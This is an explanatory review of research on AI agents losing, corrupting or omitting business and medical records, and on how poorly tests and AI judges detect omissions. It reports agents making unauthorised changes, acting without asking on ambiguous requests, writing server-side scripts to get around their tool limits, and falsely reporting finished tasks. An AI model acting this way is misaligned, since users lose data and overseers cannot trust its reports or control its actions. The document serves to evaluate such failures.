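Controlled tests avoid this selection problem because the researchers know what the records should contain and check every run. Their results vary widely with the task. After 20 edits to the same document, three leading models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted about a quarter of its content. In a test on email, calendars and support tickets, agents made an unauthorised change in 15% of runs. The rate was about 4% in runs where the request was clear and the agent fulfilled it. None of the results show how often agents delete business records they should have kept, which is what a company with customer records would most want to know.

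### Twenty edits to one document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark they built at Microsoft Research. It covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, genealogy and music notation, and uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Every edit in the benchmark comes with a second edit that reverses it. In one accounting task, the model receives the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, and splits it into a separate file for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the original, the model then receives those files and an instruction to merge them into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the merged ledger matches the original. The researchers can therefore measure the damage by comparing the two ledgers, without writing out a correct answer for each step.

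A separate program for each kind of document makes the comparison. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips from both versions and calculates their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g makes no difference. The reconstruction score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ_{k/2})

where s is the original document and ŝ_{k/2} is the version that exists after k/2 round trips. RS@20 thus compares the original with what remains after ten round trips. These are the scores of six of the 19 models, as percentages:

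| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 68.8 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

The top three models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. Results varied greatly by type of document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98% after 20 edits, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 kinds of work. Scores after two edits were also a poor predictor of scores after 20. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, then fell to 48% and 64% after 20.

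The average loss of 25% over 20 edits came mostly from a few round trips that did a lot of damage, while most did almost none. For every model, drops of at least ten points in a single round trip made up 80% or more of the total loss. This makes spot checks unreliable. If one round trip in ten goes badly wrong, someone who checks two of the ten at random has a 20% chance of checking the bad one.

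The round-trip test can fail to detect skipped steps. A model that ignored both instructions and returned the ledger unchanged would score 100%. To check whether this was happening, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. It classified 93.8% as attempts at all or part of the instruction, so the models rarely skipped the work entirely. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, and because a partial edit is probably easier to reverse, the published scores may be slightly too high.

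### Deletion or corruption?

A low score doesn't reveal whether the ledger has lost entries or contains wrong ones. For 38 of the 52 kinds of work, the researchers separated the two by counting items such as ledger entries:

- coverage = min(items returned ÷ items in the original, 1)
- deletion = 1 − coverage
- corruption = coverage − reconstruction score

Suppose an agent returns a 100-entry ledger with only 90 entries, and the result scores 0.70. Coverage is 0.90, so deletion lowered the score by 0.10 and corruption by another 0.20.

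By this measure, deletion made up 70–73% of the damage done by the two weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those shares held across all 52 kinds of work, GPT 4o would have lost about 60 points to deletion and Claude Opus 4.6 six or seven.

The count probably understates omissions. If a model drops five entries and duplicates five others, the total stays the same and the formula counts all the damage as corruption. It also counts a blank field in a surviving entry as corruption, which would include the twelve missing payment terms in the merge job. A second analysis labelled individual failures by type and gave a narrower range. Deletion accounted for 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 43% of GPT 4o's.

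Laban and colleagues suggest that people may notice deleted text more easily than corrupted text because deletion makes the document shorter. That is plausible for a recipe missing half its steps, but much less so for a customer file missing two rows.

### Tools, file size and repetition

In the main experiment the models had no tools, so they had to rewrite every file in full. To test whether smaller edits would do less damage, the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, scoring about six points lower on average after 20 edits. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3% and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

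One reason is that the models often kept rewriting whole files anyway. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits, and GPT 5.4 for 45%. Code also had less of an advantage in these tests than it would in many offices, because the researchers left out tasks that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

The usual objection to this result, and a fair one, is that the software around the models was basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* acknowledges that the set-up was simplified and unrepresentative of production systems, which can add verification steps and tools made for a particular kind of file. But the note gives no measurements of such systems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that access to files and code does not protect a document by itself, but it does not show how much a purpose-built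 system would help.

GPT 5.4 scored lower on longer documents in a test on five kinds of file, including ledgers and spreadsheets. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by 0.7 points after two edits and by 3.6 points after 20. At 25 tokens a row, a list of 1,200 customers would be 30,000 tokens, three times as long as the longest document in the test.

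GPT 5.4 did less damage when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times, finishing with 87.1%, than when it worked through different pairs, finishing with 66.9%. The headline figure may therefore overstate the risk of a job like merging 30 pairs of customers, which repeats one operation.

All these scores are also becoming outdated. The GPT models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, which dates from March 2026. The 25% loss was measured on that generation, and applying it to later models would be a guess.

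### Why a success score hides damage elsewhere

Most tests of agents on business software check for the requested result. For the merge job, such a test would check whether the 30 duplicates are gone, the 210 invoices refer to the surviving customers and five credit notes exist. It would catch the missing fifth credit note but not the two deleted customers, their 17 invoices, the twelve blank payment terms or the invented tax number, because it doesn't examine records the task never mentioned. If the agent had written the fifth credit note, the job would have counted as a complete success.

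Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, scored 729 tasks in this way on three business platforms, ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. They compared several types of agent, including one that wrote its own commands and one restricted to a fixed list of tools. Their scoring could not reveal changes nobody had asked for, so they also used the logs to audit every request an agent made to change something.

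The audit found few problems. In 200 attempts to create a single record, the agent that wrote its own commands created a duplicate twice, and one of those two attempts still passed the scoring. The agent with fixed tools created no duplicates. On tasks that only required looking up information, where any change is unwanted, the command-writing agent tried to change something in 9 of 465 attempts and the fixed-tool agent in 2 of 466. In the clearest case, three of the four models tried to replace a news feed's access token when the task was to read it. Replacing a token can do damage because it normally cancels the old one.

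These low numbers offer limited reassurance because the two searches covered only 665 of the first agent's 2,911 attempts. The searches also could not show whether an agent that was supposed to update one record had damaged another, which is the more likely way to lose a customer. The logs contain the agent's requests and the platform's replies, but not the final state of the data. On 12 tasks, the agent with fixed tools got around its limits by creating a script that ran on the server, and a log of requests does not reliably show what such a script changes.

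Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, score the requested changes and the protected content separately. Their benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. To test the scoring, they prepared files for 50 easy tasks with the correct edit plus one unrelated change, and these damaged files averaged 90 points out of 100. They also scored the unedited original files for 50 hard tasks, which earned full marks for preservation and none for the requested changes. Because a high partial score can hide damage or missing work, Wu and Wu count a task as passed only if every check succeeds.

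They applied this rule to three products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex. On the easy tasks, Codex made all 50 requested edits but passed only 42 tasks. In each of the other eight, a hidden worksheet had become visible. On the medium tasks, Codex produced 49 files with every requested change, but five of them failed for another reason, as did eight of WorkBuddy's 45. On the hard tasks, which involve three linked files, each product nearly always delivered files that opened, but none passed any of the 50 tasks.

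Some of the failures were omissions that a reader would struggle to notice. When asked to change a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, WorkBuddy wrote the new deadline but dropped the condition that the supplier must first provide a compliant invoice. In a spreadsheet, it reportedly replaced an average formula with its result, which was correct at the time but would not update if the underlying figures changed.

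No product made all the requested changes in any of the hard tasks, so all of them would have failed even without the checks on protected content. The zero on those tasks therefore doesn't measure collateral damage. The checks could also be too strict. One rejected a chart because it showed a more exact value than the reference answer, and no independent reviewers have judged whether the rejected files would have been acceptable at work.

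### Changes that nobody authorised

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks on email, calendars and tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. A program replays the agent's successful changes from the starting state, tests whether the goal has been met, and separately flags any change not on the list. If the user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and the agent also cancels the series, the agent passes the goal check but fails the authorisation check.

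Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

The 12.8% figure overstates how often ordinary successful runs include an unauthorised change. In 45 of the 201 tasks, the request was ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask which item the user meant. These tasks have no goal to meet, so the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. Without them, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

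Agents made a change without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks, although their instructions told them to ask. In one task, two emails from the same person had the same subject, and agents forwarded one without asking. An agent that has to decide whether Northgate Ltd and Northgate Foods are the same company faces a similar choice.

Success rates were a poor guide to how often models made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised changes, at 5.5%.

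These rates come from tasks with deliberate traps, such as similar names and linked records, so they don't apply directly to routine work. They also don't measure lost data. Three of the four unauthorised actions that the paper lists as most frequent add a reply, a comment or a calendar entry, and only the fourth, cancelling a meeting, removes anything.

### Steps that never happen

The test closest to the merge job is Thinkingbox. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 tasks in retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two kinds of staff support. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows the company's written policy and changes records through tools. A program then checks the database and fails the task if any change is wrong, missing or extra. For a partial refund, for example, the order must have the right status, the refund must exist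 and the records of other customers and items must be unchanged.

Each model attempted each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 66.5% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3%, which was lower than the older GPT-5.4's 65.4%.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, and on 47.5% of the tasks it succeeded all 20 times. If every attempt had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would have had a perfect record on fewer than one task in 3,000. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, so a company can learn something from a single trial of the task it plans to assign. Kimi-K3 was much less predictable. It succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time.

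Li and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by their main symptom. In 2.9% of failures, on average, the agent found the information it needed but never made the required change, such as issuing a refund. This is the clearest measure of missing entries in any of these tests. Such omissions work out to about one in 370 attempts for Claude Opus 5 and one in 30 for GPT-5.6-sol.

The true rate of missing entries must be higher, because the researchers gave each failure only one label. They labeled 79.9% of failures "tool usage", which covers agents that could not recover from an error or a failed search. Some of those agents carried on as if the action had succeeded, which also leaves a required entry out of the records. In another 10.3% of failures, a change went through but left the wrong result. These may include deletions, which the researchers did not count separately.

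The databases were also small, with 72 to 231 rows for each type of business, so the test largely excludes losses that occur when an agent reads only part of the data or fills its context window.

The tests differ in which kinds of damage they can detect:

| Test | Deleted record | Other unwanted change | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, an untouched file scores 100% |
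| Bechard and colleagues, success score | Only if the task concerns that record | Only if the task concerns that record | Yes |
| Bechard and colleagues, audit of logs | Only on tasks that asked for information | Duplicates, and any change on tasks that asked for information | No |
| Wu and Wu | Yes, within the protected content | Yes, within the protected content | Yes |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Yes, if the agent requested the deletion | Yes, if the agent requested the change | Yes, when the request is clear |
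| Li and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A test that examines only the agent's requests can miss deletions that cascade through the database. In the merge job, SABench's method would flag the two wrongly deleted customers but miss their 17 invoices, because the agent never asked to delete those. A check of the database's final state, as in Thinkingbox, can detect all 19 missing rows. But Thinkingbox would record the whole job as one failed attempt, the same result as if the agent had only forgotten one credit note.

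## Why is an invented fact easier to find than a missing one?

An invented fact is in the records, so a reviewer, human or machine, can pick it out and check it. To look for a missing fact, the reviewer has to think of it first, and often nothing in the records prompts them to. This doesn't necessarily mean that people overlook omissions more often than other errors. In the most direct test so far, doctors missed most errors of both kinds.

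### Precision and recall

Suppose an agent summarises a customer file that contains 20 facts. It states 15 of them correctly, leaves out five and invents one, so the summary makes 16 claims. Two standard measures describe the result:

- precision = correct claims ÷ all claims made = 15 ÷ 16 = 93.75%
- recall = source facts stated correctly ÷ all facts in the source = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

To calculate precision, a reviewer looks up each of the summary's 16 claims in the file. The one that isn't there is invented, and the reviewer can find it without knowing that the file holds 20 facts. To calculate recall, the reviewer has to go through the whole file and check whether each fact is in the summary.

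One measure can improve while the other stays the same or gets worse. If the agent removes the invented claim, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 75%. If it then cuts the summary to a single correct fact, precision stays at 100% but recall falls to 5%.

In the merge job, all 9,155 records left in the database belong there, so precision, counted in whole records, is 100%. There should be 9,175 records, so recall is 99.8%. Someone who has only the finished database cannot calculate recall, because the number 9,175 appears nowhere in it.

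A recall score is also only as reliable as the list of facts it is measured against. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, considered using clinicians' notes as the answer key for notes written by AI. They had AI models compare 98 of the clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and in the larger of the two collections, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. If a fact is missing from both the answer key and the AI's note, the omission doesn't lower the AI's score.

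### Checking claim by claim

Many programs that look for invented statements, known as hallucination detectors, follow a procedure that Min and colleagues set out in *FActScore* (2023). The program first splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each one against a trusted source. The score of a text y is

f(y) = (1/|A_y|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C]

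where A_y is the set of atomic facts in the text, C is the source, and the sum adds one for each fact a in A_y that the source supports. For the customer summary, the score is 15/16, the same as its precision. The five missing facts are not in A_y, so the program never examines them.

A model's overall score is the average over the texts it writes, excluding the times it declines to answer. *FActScore* acknowledges that the method measures "precision but not recall", and that a model can raise its score by answering less often or stating fewer facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, describes the same two steps and notes that every atomic fact counts equally, so a wrong middle initial lowers the score as much as a wrong bank account number.

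Some later checkers explicitly exclude omissions. Fox and three co-authors at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, published the instructions for a checker the company uses on medical notes. The checker looks for fabrications, misrepresentations and conclusions that go too far, but its instructions include the line "Omissions are NOT errors." That rule is reasonable for a tool meant to find false statements, but a hospital would be wrong to assume that a note is complete because it passed.

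A claim-by-claim checker can expose an omission if the text includes a claim about completeness. If the agent in the merge job had reported that it wrote all five credit notes, a checker with access to the database could have counted four and marked the claim false. A report that the job is done gives the checker much less to verify.

A program can also run the procedure in reverse, splitting the source into facts and looking for each one in the output, which measures recall. Fox and colleagues trace this approach to MED-OMIT, a 2023 method for medical summaries. The approach requires access to the source, which for the merge job means the database before the merge and the list of credit notes to write. Auditors who test whether accounts are complete also have to start from something outside the accounts.

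### Are people worse at noticing what is absent?

Animals learn more easily from something present than from something absent, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Sainsbury (1969), in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that differed in a single feature. The birds learned the difference when the feature was on the display that earned them food, but not when its absence signalled food.

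One explanation was that the feature predicted food better than its absence did. Between trials the birds saw neither display and got no food, so the feature was absent for long periods when nothing happened. Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, removed those gaps. Each pigeon faced a green key. For some birds, a small white square appeared on the key when pecking could bring food, and for others the square disappeared. When the signal was on for about a fifth of each session, all seven birds trained on the appearance made at least 90% of their counted pecks at the right time by the fourth day, compared with only one of the seven trained on the disappearance. The slower birds kept improving over 20 days, so pigeons could learn from absence, but less easily.

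People show a similar pattern in some tasks. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986), adults had to work out which cards with letters on them were correct. They needed fewer trials when the correct cards had a matching pair of letters than when the correct cards lacked one. However, Hearst and Wolff note that earlier research on human perception and memory found an advantage for additions under many conditions but not all.

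These experiments are closer to the twelve blank payment terms than to the two deleted customers. The pigeon could still see the green key after the square disappeared, and a clerk can still open a customer's record after the terms have gone, but a deleted customer leaves no record to open. However, the pigeon had seen the key with the square on it many times, while the clerk may never have seen the record with its terms filled in.

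Research on omission neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to whatever a description leaves out, is closer to the case of the deleted customers. Some of it uses fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches, with a final branch for all other causes. Suppose someone thinks that a flat battery explains 25% of cases in which a car won't start, and that unlisted causes explain 10%. If the battery branch is removed, the "all other" branch should rise to 35%. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, investigated why people raise it by less than they should. A manager who reviews an agent's work from a checklist may likewise underestimate what could have gone wrong outside the list.

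Automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's output, is a weaker explanation. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that this bias leads people to check a language model's writing less thoroughly. But a reviewer who barely reads a draft will miss inventions as well as omissions, so automation bias alone does not explain why omissions are harder to find.

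### Missing facts in AI-written medical notes

Much of the evidence on omissions in AI drafts comes from medicine, where products called ambient scribes listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note. Omissions were the most common kind of error in three audits, but their share of errors ranged from 54% to 86.3%.

The highest share of omissions among errors comes from an old model, GPT-4. It wrote 42 notes from 14 simulated visits for *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), and 86.3% of the errors were omissions, 10.5% were additions and 3.2% were incorrect facts. Anderson and colleagues tested five scribes on simulated visits, and omissions averaged 76.3% of errors. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 notes from two commercial products. Omissions were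 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

Omissions may dominate partly because of how the researchers counted errors. Kernberg's and Anderson's teams both graded notes against checklists of what each should contain, so every absent item counted as an error, even one that a doctor might have left out for brevity. But nine of the 13 errors that Anderson's team judged capable of causing severe harm or death involved omissions. For example, two scribes left a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy out of the note.

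Omissions made up a smaller share in a newer and stricter count by Fox's team. The team examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes and verified at least one failure in 177. Of those 177 notes, 87, or about half, contained a verified omission. These figures count notes, not individual errors, and Fox and colleagues think their method probably misses some omissions.

Omissions were also the minority in a test on more structured information. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports 46 errors in 2,160 items from simulated medication histories, 36 of them wrong entries and ten missing ones. A medication history has expected entries, such as the name, strength and dose of each drug, so it resembles a customer record more than a free-text note does. The high share of omissions in the audits may therefore come more from summarising a conversation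 than from AI in general.

Doctors' own notes have gaps too. *An intelligent listening framework for capturing encounter notes from a doctor-patient dialog* cites a 1975 study that compared 51 taped conversations at a children's clinic with the written records. The records omitted 12% of the allergies and 51% of the causes of illness that came up in the conversations.

### Do reviewers miss omissions more often?

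Biro and colleagues suggested that omissions may be the hardest errors for a doctor to find, because the doctor has to recall what is missing but only has to recognise an addition or a wrong statement. Anderson's team made a similar argument. Neither audit tested it, because they measured how often drafts contain omissions, not how often reviewers overlook them.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro, two of the same colleagues and four other researchers planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked physicians to review the replies. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, catching roughly a quarter to a third of each.

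The recall explanation predicts a gap that did not appear in this study, possibly because a doctor answering a patient has a good idea of what the reply should contain. The patient's message sets out the problem, and medical training supplies the usual warnings. A wrong statement is easy to look up, but the doctor must first doubt it, and may not doubt a plausible one. This was one study of one task, so it does not rule out a gap elsewhere.

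Reviewers have done better on other tasks. Fox's team cites a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another study, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of the words missing from reports, averaging 61.8%. This task was easier because the rest of the report could reveal that a word was missing. The range of results across studies suggests that success depends heavily on what the reviewer can compare the draft with, although the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having the source.

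Laboratory work shows that absence is often a weaker signal, but reviewers in the planted-error study did badly on both kinds of mistake. The common view that people are specially blind to omissions is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The gap is much clearer in AI checkers. Fox's team found that they were far better at detecting added or altered content than missing content.

Omissions can make up most of the errors that human reviewers miss, even if reviewers catch omissions and other errors at the same rate. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, 76 of them omissions, as in Anderson's audit. If reviewers catch 30% of each kind, they miss 53 omissions and 17 other errors.

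### From medical notes to customer records

The notes that Fox's team studied had no structured fields, so the results do not directly cover blank database fields, let alone deleted rows. A clerk reviewing the merge job would also know less about what should be there than a doctor reviewing a note. The doctor saw the patient and knows that a note should mention allergies, while the clerk may never have dealt with the two deleted customers, and no professional training would suggest that they should exist. A clerk who has only the finished customer list would probably find a smaller share of the missing rows than the quarter to a third of omissions that physicians caught. The blank payment terms should be easier to find, since a clerk knows that customers normally have them.

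Medical notes also repeat information. In the clean notes that Fox's team prepared, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, so a reader might notice a fact missing from one section because another section mentioned it. After the cascade, the clerk had no such clue that two customers had been deleted.

Omissions are easier to find in a customer database than in a doctor's notes. A doctor has to judge which parts of a conversation are worth recording, whereas a merge should keep every customer who is not a duplicate. If the company has kept the old customer list, a program can compare it with the new one and find every customer who was removed. It would find 32, and someone would still have to work out which two should have stayed. The comparison would not reveal the fifth credit note, which was never written.

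## Can an AI checker, or the agent's own report, reveal the loss?

An AI checker can reveal some losses, but it does much better when given a list of what the records should contain than when simply asked whether anything is missing. The agent's own report is poor evidence, because agents often claim to have finished tasks they failed. AI checkers tend to accept these claims.

### Comparing two versions

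The easiest test for a checker is to compare a record before and after a change. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of how well language models do this. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and changes to program code.

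The score, called F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a copy of a 100-line poem is missing ten lines. If a model lists eight lines as missing and is right about six, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 67%. If it listed the whole poem, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 score 18%.

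These are the F1 scores of five of the models, as percentages:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

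No model scored above 71.2 on average or 40.0 on code changes. The researchers then reversed the task for three models by adding lines about Harry Potter to the poems and code. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a model's context to one another. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which rely on it. For each word, the model computes a list of numbers, the query q, and compares it with another list, the key k, from every word it can draw on. The weight that word i gives to word j is

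a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) ÷ Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. The better the match, the larger the weight. An added line has keys that other words can match. A deleted line has none, and because the weights always sum to one, whatever weight it would have received goes to other words instead.

To test this explanation, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code changes rose from 35.7 to 64.9. Llama 4 Maverick's average score rose from 40.2 to 62.1. The improvement is consistent with the explanation, since the marker gave attention something to match, but doesn't prove it, because the marker also showed the model where every gap was.

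*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attention is not a fixed barrier. It repeated the test with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences. On code changes, the model scored 44.65 with one prompt and 23.36 with another. An AI agent wrote the software that ran the test, but Claude 4 Sonnet still had to read both versions and find the gaps itself. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, as do the models that led the public ranking for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) in June 2026, so newer models may well do better on code too.

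When Fu and colleagues varied the share of missing lines in the original tests, models tended to score lower on poems and number sequences with fewer gaps. Part of this may be arithmetic, since the same number of false alarms lowers precision more when there are few real gaps. The pattern is a concern for large customer files because the share missing can be far smaller than the tenth missing in the main test. The merge job lost two customers out of 1,170.

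Fu and colleagues point out, however, that a simple program could solve every task in their benchmark. An AI checker is more useful when there is no earlier version in the same form to compare against, only a conversation, an email or a list of instructions.

### Asking an AI judge whether anything is missing

Fox and colleagues tested this harder case on medical notes. They gave AI judges, which are models that review another model's work, the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, but no complete note for comparison. The researchers prepared 112 notes that contained all the facts on their checklists, then made 495 copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

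They tried eight designs for the judge, one for each combination of three choices. The instructions asked about accuracy alone or about both accuracy and completeness. The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once, or eight times with the answers combined.

For each pair of notes, the researchers checked whether the judge rated the flawed copy below the complete one:

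discrimination = P(flawed copy scores lower) + ½ × P(tie)

A judge that guessed would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the copy contained added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was missing a fact. Physicians in the earlier planted-error study, by contrast, caught omissions about as often as other errors.

Even those figures overstate how useful the judges would be, because they depend on having the complete note, and a hospital that had it wouldn't need a judge. In ordinary use, the judge sees a single note and decides whether to flag it. The best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The two yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40–42% of the incomplete notes, but also about 32% of the complete ones.

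Rewording the instructions helped only a little. Composo's own judge caught 16.4% of omissions when its prompt included the line telling it that omissions are not errors, 13.1% without that line, and 25.6% with an explicit instruction to report omissions. It wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes with each of the three prompts. When the researchers used software to search for better prompts, no improvement carried over to new notes.

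The main experiments used one GPT-family model without reasoning, to reflect the cost limits of everyday use. Letting the model reason raised one design's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but discrimination on added and altered content rose too, so the gap remained. A Gemini judge also showed this gap, though one of its designs caught 19–21% of omissions while wrongly flagging at most 3.6% of complete notes. If the open question works poorly with one model, it may not work poorly with another.

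### Checking a list of facts

The judges improved when they first listed what the note should contain. One method does this in four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the facts that matter, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it present or absent.
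4. A program flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The other method uses one prompt that tells a model to list the facts and check them before it scores the note. An automatic optimiser wrote this prompt during an earlier search. The prompt had seemed useless until the researchers gave the model enough room to follow it.

| | Four-step method | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
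| The same, when the missing fact was critical | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Omissions caught when the note restated the fact elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. In a comparison on a smaller set of notes, a judge that was asked an open question got 0.57 on omissions. It got 0.63 when it had the list in its prompt but still gave one overall score. A judge that answered separately for each fact got 0.79.

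Averaging those separate answers loses much of their benefit. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact out of 38 barely changes an average. It would be even smaller in the merge job, where 20 missing rows out of 9,175 would lower the average by 0.2 points. A rule that is triggered by any single missing item avoids this problem.

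Both methods fail when the missing fact also appears elsewhere in the note, such as when a finding disappears from the examination section but remains in the diagnosis. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of commercial products, reports the same limitation. In a medical note, this is the least harmful kind of omission because a careful reader could still find the fact. It could do more harm in a business system. If a customer's payment terms are blank but an old invoice mentions 30 days, a checker that reads both may find the terms and pass the record, even though the billing software reads only the blank field.

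False alarms matter more when omissions are rare. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 notes lack an important fact. At the rates in the table, the four-step method would flag about 25 of those and 24 complete notes. If only ten notes lacked an important fact, it would flag two or three of them and 27 complete ones.

The rates also changed on real notes from commercial scribes. The four-step method caught 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission but also flagged 22.4% of the notes that a review panel had cleared. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions, because the panel had a strict standard for confirming an omission and could have cleared incomplete notes. After the researchers reset the single prompt's cut-off, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and flagged 5.2% of the cleared notes. A company would have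 to reset the cut-off using its own records.

The four-step method comes from Composo, which has a commercial interest in evaluation tools. It also resembles the way the researchers built the test, which could have given it an advantage. In its favour, a cruder list-based method with different prompts did about as well at telling flawed notes from complete ones. A physician who co-wrote the paper also reviewed ten notes on which the four-step method and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which, and sided with the four-step method every time. Fox and colleagues have published their test notes, prompts and judgements, though not the commercial products' notes, so others can repeat most of the work.

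For the merge job, the list would come from the old database and the company's instructions, with one item for each of the 9,175 records that should exist. An AI checker that wrongly reported one item in 1,000 as absent would produce about nine false alarms alongside the 20 real losses. A database query can look up the same items without these mistakes, so the company would need AI only for instructions written in ordinary language. The list would not cover the twelve blank payment terms, which need separate checks for each field.

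### How often agents falsely report success

The merge agent's report that the job is done is a false success, which is common when agents fail. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted false successes in two existing collections of test runs. The larger, tau2-bench, has 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families served simulated customers. A program checked whether each run left the records as the task required. The other, AppWorld, covers personal tasks such as payments and shopping. Advani used 1,879 failed AppWorld runs in which the agent had recorded either success or failure.

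| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% |

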